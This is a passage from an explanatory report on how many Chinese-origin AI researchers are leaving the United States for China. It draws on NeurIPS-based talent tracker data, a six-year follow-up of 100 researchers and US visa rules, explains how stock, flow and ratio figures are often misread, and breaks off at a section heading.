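# Chinese AI researchers returning from the United States: how many, why, and what it means for frontier AI

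## What is being claimed about Chinese AI researchers leaving America?

Researchers from China do a large part of the AI research in American universities and companies. Many of them earned a first degree in China and a doctorate in the United States, then took a job there. In Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, estimates that they do a quarter to a third of American AI research. Since 2025, newspapers and think tanks have reported that some of these researchers are going home. Many of the reports call this a "reverse brain drain", meaning the return of skilled people a country had lost to other countries.

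Studies rarely have data on researchers' citizenship, so most go by the country of the first degree. They define a Chinese-origin researcher as someone with an undergraduate degree from a university in China, and a returnee as one who studied or worked abroad and now works in China. This method misclassifies some people. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a man named Wang, who grew up in China and finished school in Nanjing in 2013 but would usually be counted as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley.

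### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strongest claim is that a reverse brain drain is moving the frontier of AI, meaning the work behind the most capable models, from the United States to China, though few writers assert all of that at once. Geopolitical Futures' *The AI Talent Race* (2026) describes a "credible reverse brain drain" that seems to be emerging and is gradually weakening an American advantage. Liu (2026) writes in *The returnees* that the researchers going back are reshaping "the global balance of tech talent". Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes a "growing wave" of returning professionals in *Going home, young sci-tech returnees plug into China's innovation drive* (2026), though its opening example, a Harvard-trained maker of brain-computer interfaces, began his move to Hangzhou in 2018. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, says the threat lies in the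 supply of young researchers. It cites conversations with an unnamed researcher at a leading lab and with friends at Stanford, who said that many of the exciting papers on training models from human feedback now come from China.

The boldest numbers are in The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*. The Economist traced the education of researchers with papers at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), whose authors serve as a sample of elite researchers. About 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. The Economist calculated that if the trend of the past decade continues, researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. The forecast is about where researchers work, and much of the growth behind it comes from people who never left China. Most Chinese researchers who finish graduate degrees in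 America still stay on to work, according to the same article.

The weak form of the claim is that more individuals are going back than before. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, reporting for CNN in 2025, counted at least 85 scientists who had left American posts for full-time jobs at Chinese research institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. The count covers all of science, and a little over half a dozen of the 85 work on AI. It leaves out scientists moving to the United States, so it can't show the balance between departures and arrivals. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) puts departures across all fields in the thousands and dates the acceleration to the 2010s. International Intrigue's *IS China winning the AI talent race?* describes a "steady but quiet stream" of top AI experts and names two professors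 as examples, one of whom moved in 2020.

Some Chinese AI researchers have left America, but it doesn't follow that they are leaving en masse. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) asked whether researchers were returning "en masse". They followed up 100 people who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that ten were at Chinese institutions six years later.

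A rival account gives returnees little importance. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. That is too absolute. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, examined the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by the Chinese lab DeepSeek and found that over half had never held an affiliation outside China, so a sizeable minority had. Hoover distinguishes between a retention problem, because America trains researchers who then leave, and Chinese independence, because China now produces frontier researchers without American help. A more generous visa policy might ease the retention problem but would do little about China's independence.

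Others doubt that these returns are a serious loss for the United States. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that press coverage focuses on why famous scientists leave and seldom examines how much the country they left has lost. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, describes a competition between the two countries' systems for training and using talent, in which it matters little where any one scientist works.

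### From a Chinese university to an American green card

A Chinese graduate who wants an American research career needs a series of permissions, and at each stage may leave or be refused.

To do a doctorate in America, a Chinese graduate needs a place on a programme and an F-1 student visa from an American consulate. Some never apply, some are turned down, and some lose their place afterwards. The Economist reported that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese. According to Simon's figures, Chinese enrolment at all levels of American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019.

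A doctorate usually takes five years or more. The visa governs entry, so a student who flies home for a funeral or a holiday may need a new one to return. Sheehan and Zhuang write that, from 2018, long renewal delays left Chinese students unsure whether they would finish their degrees. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), people without American citizenship earn nearly half of the country's AI-relevant doctorates.

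After graduation, international students can work in the United States under Optional Practical Training, which extends their student status. Under the rules of the past decade, it has lasted one year, with two more for graduates in science and engineering. This is a natural time to compare offers from both countries, so a graduate who goes home at this point may not have been turned down by anyone.

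To stay longer, most need an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that the employer applies for. Congress limits new H-1Bs for companies to 85,000 a year, and the government holds a lottery when employers ask for more. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the limit, so a new assistant professor avoids the lottery that a new engineer at a start-up faces. Someone who loses the lottery may try again while their training permission lasts, move to an office abroad, seek an O-1 visa for "extraordinary ability", or leave. Cost can also keep people from getting an H-1B. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1Bs, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

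An H-1B visa normally lasts up to six years. To stay permanently, a researcher needs a green card, which an employer can sponsor and some researchers can apply for based on their own record. But the law limits how many green cards go each year to people born in any one country, so applicants born in China often wait for years, while their right to remain depends on having a job.

Students think about these stages well ahead. At NeurIPS in December 2025, Nikkei Asia met a doctoral student from Texas who thought, but was not sure, that O-1 holders "should be OK". Another, from Florida, was debating whether to seek permanent residence and a job in the defence industry, and a third, from Princeton, was considering ByteDance. A later count of returnees might include any of them alongside a tenured professor who had held a green card for twenty years, even though the professor chose to leave and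 the graduate may have left after losing a visa lottery.

### When China was the one that worried

For most of the period since 1978, when China began letting students go abroad again, few of those who left returned. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later.

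AI followed the same pattern. MacroPolo (2019), a Chicago think tank that has since closed, counted about 100 NeurIPS authors with undergraduate degrees from China in 2009 and nearly 1,000 a decade later, around a quarter of all authors. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported the same year that about three-quarters of these researchers worked outside China, 85% of them in the United States. That means about 64 of every 100 were in the United States and 25 were in China.

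Part of the reason was the work. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that, until recently, there were very few chances to do leading AI research in China, and that anyone who wanted to do the best work had to go to the United States.

Beijing saw this as a problem and funded a series of recruitment programmes from 2006, of which the Thousand Talents Plan became the best known. Its 2017 national AI strategy promised competitive pay to bring top scientists home. The return of scientists was well under way before the headlines of 2025, though it started from a very low base. In all sciences together, Stanford SCCEI counts 31 returning scientists in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, with more than half of the total coming from the United States. The share of Chinese doctoral graduates who stay in America had meanwhile slipped to about 83% by 2023.

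Some returns to China are temporary. Joy Dantong Ma, who did the MacroPolo analysis, told MIT Technology Review that many Chinese researchers earned an American doctorate, spent the first part of their career in China and then moved back to the United States. A count taken while they were in China would include them among America's losses, even though they later came back.

### The employers on each side

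Four American companies come up most often. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models. In March 2026, one of them led the Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes, and was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up a "superintelligence lab" in 2025 and reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to attract senior staff from rivals, according to a column on Magzter.

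On the Chinese side, DeepSeek startled its American competitors with its R1 model in January 2025. Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, makes the Kimi models. Fortune (2026) called its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, the largest open-source model ever released. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops Qwen, a family of open-weight models, meaning that it publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run and adapt. Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, recently hired its chief AI scientist from OpenAI. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, made Dola-Seed 2.0, the top Chinese model in the Arena ranking. ByteDance also has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so a researcher can join a Chinese company without leaving the United States, and counts by employer will not always match counts by country.

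### Stock, flow, retention rate and stay rate

Much of the confusion over the strong claim comes from four measures that sound alike. A stock is the number of researchers in a place at one moment. A flow is the number who move from one place to another in a given period. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who work there, whether they never left or came back. The stay rate is the share of foreign graduates of American doctoral programmes who still live in the United States some years after graduating.

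In an invented example, 100 researchers have first degrees from Chinese universities. Forty work in China, and the other sixty have American doctorates and work in the United States. Over the next five years, nobody returns to China, and another 100 people enter the field from Chinese universities. Eighty of them stay in China and twenty go to the United States.

| | In China | In the United States | China's retention rate |
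|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Five years later | 120 | 80 | 60% |

China's retention rate has risen from 40% to 60%, and the number of Chinese-origin researchers working there has tripled. Nobody moved from America to China, so the stay rate of the original sixty is 100%, and America has a third more Chinese-origin researchers than it started with. If six of the sixty had gone home, the stay rate would be 90%, which would make news, but the retention rate would reach only 63%. In this example, nearly all of the rise in the retention rate comes from growth in China's home workforce.

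The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives China 40.6% of top AI researchers in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The report attributes the change to researchers who chose to stay in China, though a reader could easily mistake it for an exodus because the figures show each country's share of researchers and don't count moves between countries. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) gives 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one in China who made the opposite journey. That ratio reflects the accumulated result of past moves, so it could hold even if more researchers are now returning to China. MacroPolo's *The Talent* criticised most maps of AI talent for this kind of reliance on a snapshot of a single moment.

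Surveys of students' plans are not directly comparable with stay rates, which measure where people live. Some students who plan to return to China will stay in America because they get a good job offer. ICAS, a think tank on US-China relations, nonetheless compares a recent survey, in which students were roughly split between staying in America and returning to China, with a stay rate of 87% a decade earlier, and calls the reversal striking.

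### What has to be true for returns to matter

Even if more Chinese AI researchers are returning from the United States than before, this changes frontier AI only if enough of them go, they are the right people, they bring something useful, and they join labs that can use it.

How much the departures matter depends on who leaves as well as how many. Ten departures in a hundred over six years is a small loss, but Sheehan and Zhuang found that two of the ten had founded start-ups and two had taken leading roles at large technology companies. One of the founders was Yang, whose Moonshot now competes near the frontier. A few such people could matter more than a thousand ordinary returnees. Long lists of departing scientists, meanwhile, can mean little for AI. The CNN tally includes a nuclear physicist, a neurobiologist and several mathematicians, whose moves may help Chinese science but don't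 add anyone to a team that trains large models.

It is harder to say what knowledge a returnee brings. Researchers in China can use published papers and open-weight models without anyone moving there, so the argument rests on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and which papers and code do not record. Examples include which promising ideas a lab tried and dropped, or how to rescue a training run that has started to go wrong. The returnee has to know something that their new colleagues do not, and those colleagues are learning more every year if the Hoover Institution is right about China's independence.

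The lab must also be able to use a returning researcher's skills. The United States still has a major lead in the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, and therefore in the computing power that frontier work depends on. A researcher who specializes in running enormous training jobs is less valuable to an employer that cannot run them, while one who is good at getting more out of fewer chips may be more valuable in Beijing than in California.

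## Where do AI researchers from China work now?

Most AI researchers from China now work in China. Among NeurIPS 2025 authors with a first degree from a Chinese university, about 69% worked in China and 21% in the United States. In 2019, 34% worked in China and 56% in the United States.

Both sets of numbers come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a series of studies that sample researchers who published papers at NeurIPS and record where they studied and where they work now. Much of the press coverage of the competition for AI talent relies on this series, often at second or third hand, and some of it contains errors introduced in the retelling.

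### How the Tracker counts people

MacroPolo started the series in 2020, using authors from the 2019 conference, and repeated it for 2022. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, the project moved to Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang wrote the edition on the 2025 conference, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026.

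All three editions treat a NeurIPS paper as the mark of an elite researcher because the conference rejects most submissions. In 2022 it accepted about a quarter. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages for each author's current employer and the university and country of their first and highest degrees. If an author listed several employers, staff used the email address on the paper to choose one.

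MacroPolo's Tracker lists doctoral students as working at their university, so a student from China doing a doctorate at Stanford counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States, even if she plans to go home. MacroPolo also includes Hong Kong in China, so a professor who leaves California for Hong Kong counts as having moved to China.

The staff also recorded each author's location separately from that of the employer's headquarters. This may be why two accounts of the 2019 data differ slightly. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) counts the Chinese-origin researchers located in China and gets 34%, while Sheehan and Zhuang count those at Chinese institutions and get 37%.

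The first two editions used small samples. MacroPolo randomly selected 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. It estimated the margin of error at 7% for the conference as a whole and somewhat higher for any group within it, such as researchers from China.

The 2025 edition is much larger because it uses career histories that researchers post themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, so nobody had to search for each author by hand. Stan reports that the team processed these histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results. The edition covers 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors.

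With 10,280 authors in the sample, chance alone would shift the main percentages by only about a point. The bigger concern is that the sample isn't random. It includes only authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories the team could both establish, according to *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a South Korean business newspaper. If engineers at American companies fill in their profiles less fully than doctoral students in Beijing do, the study overstates China's share, and adding more authors of the same kind would not correct this.

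The Economist's separate count of the same conference suggests how large such errors might be. It found that 51% of authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Ma's Washington Post article. Carnegie's figure is 57%. The two counts are closer on where people work. The Economist has 37% in China and 32% in the United States, and Carnegie has 41% and 34%. China leads in both, by five points in The Economist's count and a little over six in Carnegie's.

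The group counted as "elite" is also several times larger than it was in 2019. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers that year and 5,823 in 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment still calls their authors the "Navy Seals" of the field.

### China overtakes the United States

In the 2025 sample, 4,174 researchers worked in China and 3,514 in the United States. Every other place had far fewer, including Europe without Britain (706), South Korea (487) and Britain (312). Three years earlier, the United States had a larger share than China, at 46% to 27%.

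The table compares the three conferences. It has two columns for 2022 because MacroPolo's original figures for that year differ from those in the new edition. Figures with an asterisk are calculated from numbers in the newer study.

| | 2019 | 2022, MacroPolo's original | 2022, in the new edition | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | about 3,150* | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
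| All authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| All authors working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China (retention rate) | 34% | not given | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States | 56% | not given | 32% | 21% |
| Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States | 27% | 38% | 32%* | 36%* |

China's retention rate is still well below America's. Of researchers with an American first degree, 89% work in the United States. The equivalent figures are 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

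In 2022 more of these authors worked at Google than at any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. In 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University took the first two places. Five of the top ten were Chinese universities, and Google, in seventh place, was the only company still in the top ten.

### Two sets of figures for 2022

In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang wrote that 42% of NeurIPS authors in 2022 worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. Nine months later, another branch of the same think tank gave 46% and 27% for the same conference. The earlier figures seem to be the ones MacroPolo first published. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, reported from MacroPolo's data that China's share had risen by 17 points since 2019. Adding that to the 2019 share of 11% gives 28%.

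The most likely explanation is that Carnegie China recalculated the 2022 figures from a larger sample. MacroPolo's entire 2022 sample, from every country, was 867 people. 헤럴드경제 미주판 reports that the new edition's figures for that year include 1,460 researchers with Chinese first degrees, and that they make up 46.3% of the total, which would imply a sample of about 3,150 authors. The four-point difference between the two samples is well within MacroPolo's margin of error.

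It hardly matters whether China's share in 2022 was 27% or 28%. The choice of baseline matters more for another of Carnegie's findings, that the United States "remains a magnet" for Chinese talent. The evidence is that the share of America's AI researchers with Chinese first degrees rose from about 32% in 2022, on the new baseline, to 36%. But MacroPolo's original figure for 2022, which Nikkei Asia quotes, was 38%, which would mean the share fell slightly.

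The new edition's comparison is probably better, because it includes more people in both the first and last years. Still, the two estimates for 2022 differ by six points, which is more than the rise.

### More graduates, and more of them staying

Two things determine how many of the world's elite researchers are Chinese-origin and work in China: the share of all authors with a first degree from China, and the share of those graduates who work there. Multiplying the two gives:

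- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 0.26, or 26% of all authors
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 0.39, or 39% of all authors

This 13-point rise accounts for nearly all of China's gain. Researchers who work in China but earned their first degree elsewhere add only about one point in either year.

About half of the rise comes from China producing a larger share of the field, and half from more of its graduates working at home. If China's share of graduates had risen to 57% while retention stayed at 57%, the result would be 0.57 × 0.57, or about 32%, a gain of six points. If retention had risen to 69% while the share of graduates stayed at 46%, the result would be 0.46 × 0.69, also about 32%, a gain of between five and six points. The remaining point or so comes from the two changes together, because the additional graduates also stayed at the higher rate.

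The first half depends on how many people Chinese universities train and how many of them get papers into NeurIPS, so it didn't require anyone to leave the United States. 凤凰网 reports that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most NeurIPS authors in 2025 were Chinese. Tsinghua had educated 4% of all the authors, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had educated 1%, the most of any American university.

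Less famous universities have also contributed to the growth. MIT Technology Review reported that the largest jump in the decade to 2018 came between 2017 and 2018, mainly because second-tier Chinese universities had rushed to open AI programmes.

The other half, the rise in retention, could include returnees, since the rate counts them together with people who never left.

Other evidence suggests that most of the researchers behind the rise had not been abroad. About three-fifths of researchers with Chinese first degrees went on to further study in China, according to data from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. In 2019, 56% of Chinese-origin researchers were in the United States. If a tenth of them went home over the next six years, as in the follow-up where ten of 100 researchers left America for China, the retention rate would have risen by about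 six points, from 34% to 40%. It had reached 69% by 2025. Nearly all of the remaining 29 points would have to come from people who entered the field later and either stayed in China or went back soon after a foreign degree.

Most of the increase in the retention rate seems to have come before newspapers began writing about a reverse brain drain. The rate rose by 23 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 between 2022 and 2025. The first figure is rough because the 2019 sample included only about 200 Chinese-origin researchers.

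The share of all authors working in the United States fell by 12 points, from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025. Chinese-origin researchers in America went from about 15% of all authors to 12%, so they account for less than three of those points. Most of the rest came from a decline in the share of authors who had studied outside China, including Americans. People with an American first degree fell from 20% of all authors to 13% because the field grew faster than their numbers did. Almost nine in ten of them still worked in the United States in 2025.

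Chinese researchers' choices still contributed to the fall in the American total. If they had been as likely to work in America in 2025 as in 2022, they would have made up 18% of all authors there instead of 12%, and the American total would have been about 40%, roughly halving the fall.

### What the 30:1 ratio compares

Carnegie's study also gives a "balance of talent flows" between the two countries of 30 to 1. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, defined as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. Origin means the country where a researcher earned their first degree, so the ratio compares people who moved to the United States after studying at a Chinese university with those who moved to China after studying at an American one.

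Many readers have taken the figure for a ratio of Chinese researchers who stay in America to those who go back. The Straits Times summary, which mentions a single researcher in China who "made the opposite journey", can be read that way. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, goes further, describing one researcher making "the reverse move from the United States to China" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America.

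The ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with US-origin researchers in China, so it doesn't count returnees in either group. When a researcher with a first degree from Tsinghua leaves Seattle for Shanghai, the first number falls by one, but the second stays the same because her first degree is Chinese. The study's figures imply about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and about 42 US-origin researchers in China. If 100 of the 1,250 returned to China, which would be a very large movement, the ratio would fall only from 30 to about 27.

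A few people can also change the ratio a lot, because one side is so small. The 2022 sample included about 460 Chinese-origin researchers in America, so a ratio of 46 to 1 means only about ten people had gone the other way. Another five would have lowered the ratio to 31 to 1, so the apparent narrowing since 2022 could be little more than chance.

Some of the 42 may be from China. Wang, Brookings' example of a man from China with a Berkeley degree, would count as a US-origin researcher in China if he went home to work. The ratio may therefore include some real returnees, counted among the people readers assume are foreigners.

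Chinese-origin researchers rose from 32% to 36% of all researchers working in the United States, but the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work there fell from 32% to 21%. Both are possible because there are so many more Chinese-origin researchers than before. IANS confuses the two shares, a mistake similar to its earlier one, when it reports Ma as saying that the share that fell, "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States", had increased.

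### Gains and losses that took decades

For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment puts America's net gain at 2,145 researchers and China's net loss at 1,729. This sounds like a year's worth of arrivals and departures, but the raw counts in 헤럴드경제 미주판 suggest otherwise. They fit together like this:

| | First degree there, now working elsewhere | First degree elsewhere, now working there | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
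| United States | 155 | 2,300 | +2,145 |
| China | 1,847 | 118 | −1,729 |

Of the 5,903 people in the sample with a Chinese first degree, 1,847 work abroad and 4,056 work in China. Another 118 came from elsewhere, bringing the number who work in China to 4,174. These figures are stocks, not flows, so the "loss" covers everyone in the sample who studied in China and now works abroad, whenever they left. A professor who moved from Beijing to Pittsburgh in 1998, for example, would count towards China's net loss in 2025.

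The numbers also count people in a sample covering 40% of one conference, so they are not national totals. They do clearly show that China's AI research depends little on foreigners. About 97% of the researchers working in China took their first degree there, while only about 35% of those working in the United States had an American first degree.

### Are fewer Chinese researchers coming to America?

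If returns are a small part of the change, the supply of new arrivals matters more. The United States has mostly recruited Chinese researchers as students. In its 2019 edition, MacroPolo found that most international researchers at American institutions had first come for graduate school. Of the Chinese-origin researchers who finished graduate school in America, 88% stayed to work and 10% went back to China. Because so few leave after graduating, America loses far more, on average, when a student never comes than when one comes and might later leave.

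The share of Chinese-origin authors who work in America fell from 56% in 2019 to 32% in 2022 and 21% in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing before the 2025 data came out, saw signs that more talented researchers were "simply choosing to remain in China" and called the trend potentially ominous. The Carnegie Endowment gives two likely reasons: graduates can more easily find work in China's booming AI industry, and tighter visa rules have made it harder for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering to enter the United States.

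Although America's share fell, the number of Chinese researchers working there may still have grown. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number of Chinese-origin authors in America rose by roughly 80%, while the number in China more than tripled.

The share can fall even if no one changes their plans. If graduates of the top few Chinese universities kept going to America as often as before, but dozens of other universities whose graduates seldom went abroad began to publish at NeurIPS, the average would fall. This is likely to be part of the explanation, because AI programmes have surged at second-tier universities, but the Tracker's published percentages aren't broken down by university.

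Student numbers measure arrivals more directly, but they are usually too broad. The peak of 372,000 Chinese students in 2019, which Simon cites, includes undergraduates and students in every subject. A fall from that peak could come largely from business students while the number of AI doctoral students stays the same, or the reverse.

The conference data also lag behind events by several years. A fourth-year doctoral student in the United States who had a paper at NeurIPS in December 2025 would have applied around the end of 2021. The visa restriction that the Carnegie Endowment cites dates from June 2020, so it has had time to affect who appears on the author lists. IANS notes that recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding may not show up in the data yet. Most of their effect on new doctoral students would appear towards the end of the decade.

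American AI research depends more on researchers of Chinese origin than it did in 2020, so the United States has less room to lose them. That year, MacroPolo calculated what would happen if the United States expelled all of them and they all went to China. The United States would have lost 29% of its top researchers, and its lead over China would have shrunk by two-thirds. In the same scenario with the 2025 sample, the United States would lose about 1,250 of its 3,514 researchers, or 36%. China, which is already ahead, would then have 2.4 times as many as the United States. Nobody expects a total expulsion, but the United States might fail to attract such researchers in the future.

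China's researchers are also younger. City AM reports that nearly half are still students, compared with around 30% in the West. These students have yet to choose where to spend their careers, so the split between the two countries is more likely to change than if it included only professors.

### The wider the count, the larger China's lead

Other ways of counting give China a much larger advantage, or none. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. China has more than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. Writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) cites a study co-authored by a United Nations agency that counted 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. The Chinese Academy of Sciences employed the most, with 3,453, while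 Tencent employed 992.

China leads by more than 3.5 to one in Digital Science's figures and by about 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors, probably because the two counts differ in how selective they are. MacroPolo noticed a similar pattern in citation-based studies, where China's share grows as the threshold for including a paper falls.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for the 955 authors whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation in 2022, roughly the top 2% of the field. China has since overtaken the United States in the wider sample, so this may no longer hold.

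The way a study credits papers can also change which country ranks first. A chart that circulated widely in 2026 showed Chinese universities dominating another global AI conference. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) explains that the chart gave every institution a full point for each paper it had any part in. When the analyst who made the chart split one point per paper among the institutions involved, mainland China had 28.1% of the points and the United States 28.3%.

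The Tracker counts people, which avoids this problem but gives the twentieth author of a paper as much weight as the one who had the idea. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined every paper at NeurIPS 2025 instead of a sample and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the research. This at least suggests that China's prominence in the Tracker is more than an accident of sampling.

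### Researchers who don't publish

All of these counts miss people who do not publish. This is a serious gap for studying frontier AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep much of their most valuable work private. A researcher who leaves a university for one of these companies and stops submitting papers drops out of the Tracker, even though she may now have more influence on frontier AI than before.

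This is a common career path. Of the 87 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang found still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, and many of those had moved there from universities since 2019. Microsoft and Meta may have dropped out of the top ten institutions partly for the same reason, though the growth of Chinese universities alone could have displaced them.

The omission probably makes the United States look weaker than it is. Chinese labs keep secrets too, but several publish their models' parameters, along with technical reports that list many names, so their staff are easier to find. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people are missing on each side.

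NeurIPS data also leave out most of the engineers who keep large clusters of chips running, because their work seldom leads to a conference paper. MacroPolo acknowledges a debate over whether a country gains more from a small elite or from a large workforce of less specialised engineers, but doesn't try to settle it.

Among NeurIPS authors in the United States, 36% have a first degree from a Chinese university. The few figures available for closed labs don't match this closely. Half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according to a leaked list described by 凤凰网, while The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

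## How many have gone back to China from the United States?

About one in ten of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 had gone back to China by 2025. At that rate, around 50 researchers who publish at NeurIPS would return each year. Both figures are rough and exclude many who return right after finishing a degree.

Other published figures look much higher. The Economist published a figure of 28%, and in a LinkedIn survey 59% of Chinese doctoral students abroad planned to go back. Official American statistics show that more than four-fifths of Chinese doctoral graduates are still in the United States five years after graduating. These figures can all be true because they cover different people over different periods.

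### A hundred researchers, six years later

The most direct evidence comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who in 2025 looked up where 100 researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample were working.

| Position in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| **Still at American institutions** | **87** |
| Companies | 41 |
| University professors | 40 |
| Finishing a doctorate or in a postdoctoral job | 6 |
| **At Chinese institutions** | **10** |
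| University professors | 5 |
| Founders of start-ups | 2 |
| Leading roles at large technology companies | 2 |
| Job not given | 1 |
| **In other countries** | **3** |

More than half of the 41 at American companies work for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Three of the 87 have founded start-ups in the United States, compared with two of the ten who went to China. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well America had kept these people, given the political tension of those years.

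Ten departures in six years is about 1.7% of the group a year. But Sheehan and Zhuang sampled only 100 people, and a different 100 from the same conference might have included six returnees or fifteen. The true share over the six years is probably between 5% and 17%, or roughly 1% to 3% a year.

The sample is also too small to detect a sudden change. At 1.7% a year, one or two of the 100 would leave in a typical year. Tripling the rate in 2025 would have added only three or four people to the total, and a total of ten could occur with or without that increase. The follow-up is good evidence against a mass departure between 2019 and 2025, but it can't rule out a sharp rise in the last few months of that period.

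Sheehan and Zhuang also count researchers by employer, so someone who joined ByteDance's San Jose office could appear among the ten, and someone who moved to Microsoft's lab in Beijing could appear among the 87. They compare two points in time, so anyone who spent three years in Shanghai in between and then came back to the United States counts as having stayed.

### Where 28% comes from

The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference and picked out the authors who had a first degree from China and a graduate degree from abroad. In 2025, 28% of them were working in China, compared with 12% of the equivalent group in the 2019 data.

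MacroPolo's 2019 sample had only about 200 Chinese-origin researchers, so 12% of those with foreign degrees is at most about two dozen people. Still, the gap between 12% and 28% is too large to be due to chance.

Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 10% is lower partly because The Economist's 28% includes people who studied in any foreign country, such as Britain or Singapore, and went home without ever having lived in the United States. The two figures also cover different periods. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were in the United States in 2019 and counted those who left afterwards. The Economist's group includes people who went home long before 2019, and others who finished a foreign degree in 2024 and went home that summer. Because its 28% combines returns over many years, it can't be turned into a yearly rate.

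The 28% may also be inflated, because it includes only people who still publish. Suppose there were 100 researchers with foreign degrees, 12 in China and 88 abroad. If 57 of those abroad joined companies that keep their research private, only 43 would still publish at the conference. The 12 in China would then make up 28% of them, although nobody had moved. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers abroad are unlikely to have stopped publishing while everyone in China continued, so at least some of the rise is probably real. But some researchers in America do stop publishing when they join closed labs, and The Economist adds that Chinese researchers often need conference papers to win promotion. Both would push the figure up.

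By a rough estimate from the same data, returnees from all countries make up about one in six of the Chinese-origin researchers at the conference who work in China. About three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China, so at most two-fifths studied abroad. If 28% of those returned, they make up about 11% of all Chinese-origin researchers at the conference (0.4 × 0.28). By The Economist's count, 68% of Chinese-origin researchers work in China, and 11% is about one-sixth of 68%.

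The return rate is higher still in a sample drawn from a Chinese employer. The Hoover Institution found that most DeepSeek authors who had trained in the United States had gone back to China, and that the length of their stay in America did little to predict who returned. The finding is useful for understanding DeepSeek, but the rate shouldn't be applied to Chinese researchers in general, because people who trained in America and took jobs at Google had little chance of appearing on a DeepSeek paper.

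### What happens after an American doctorate

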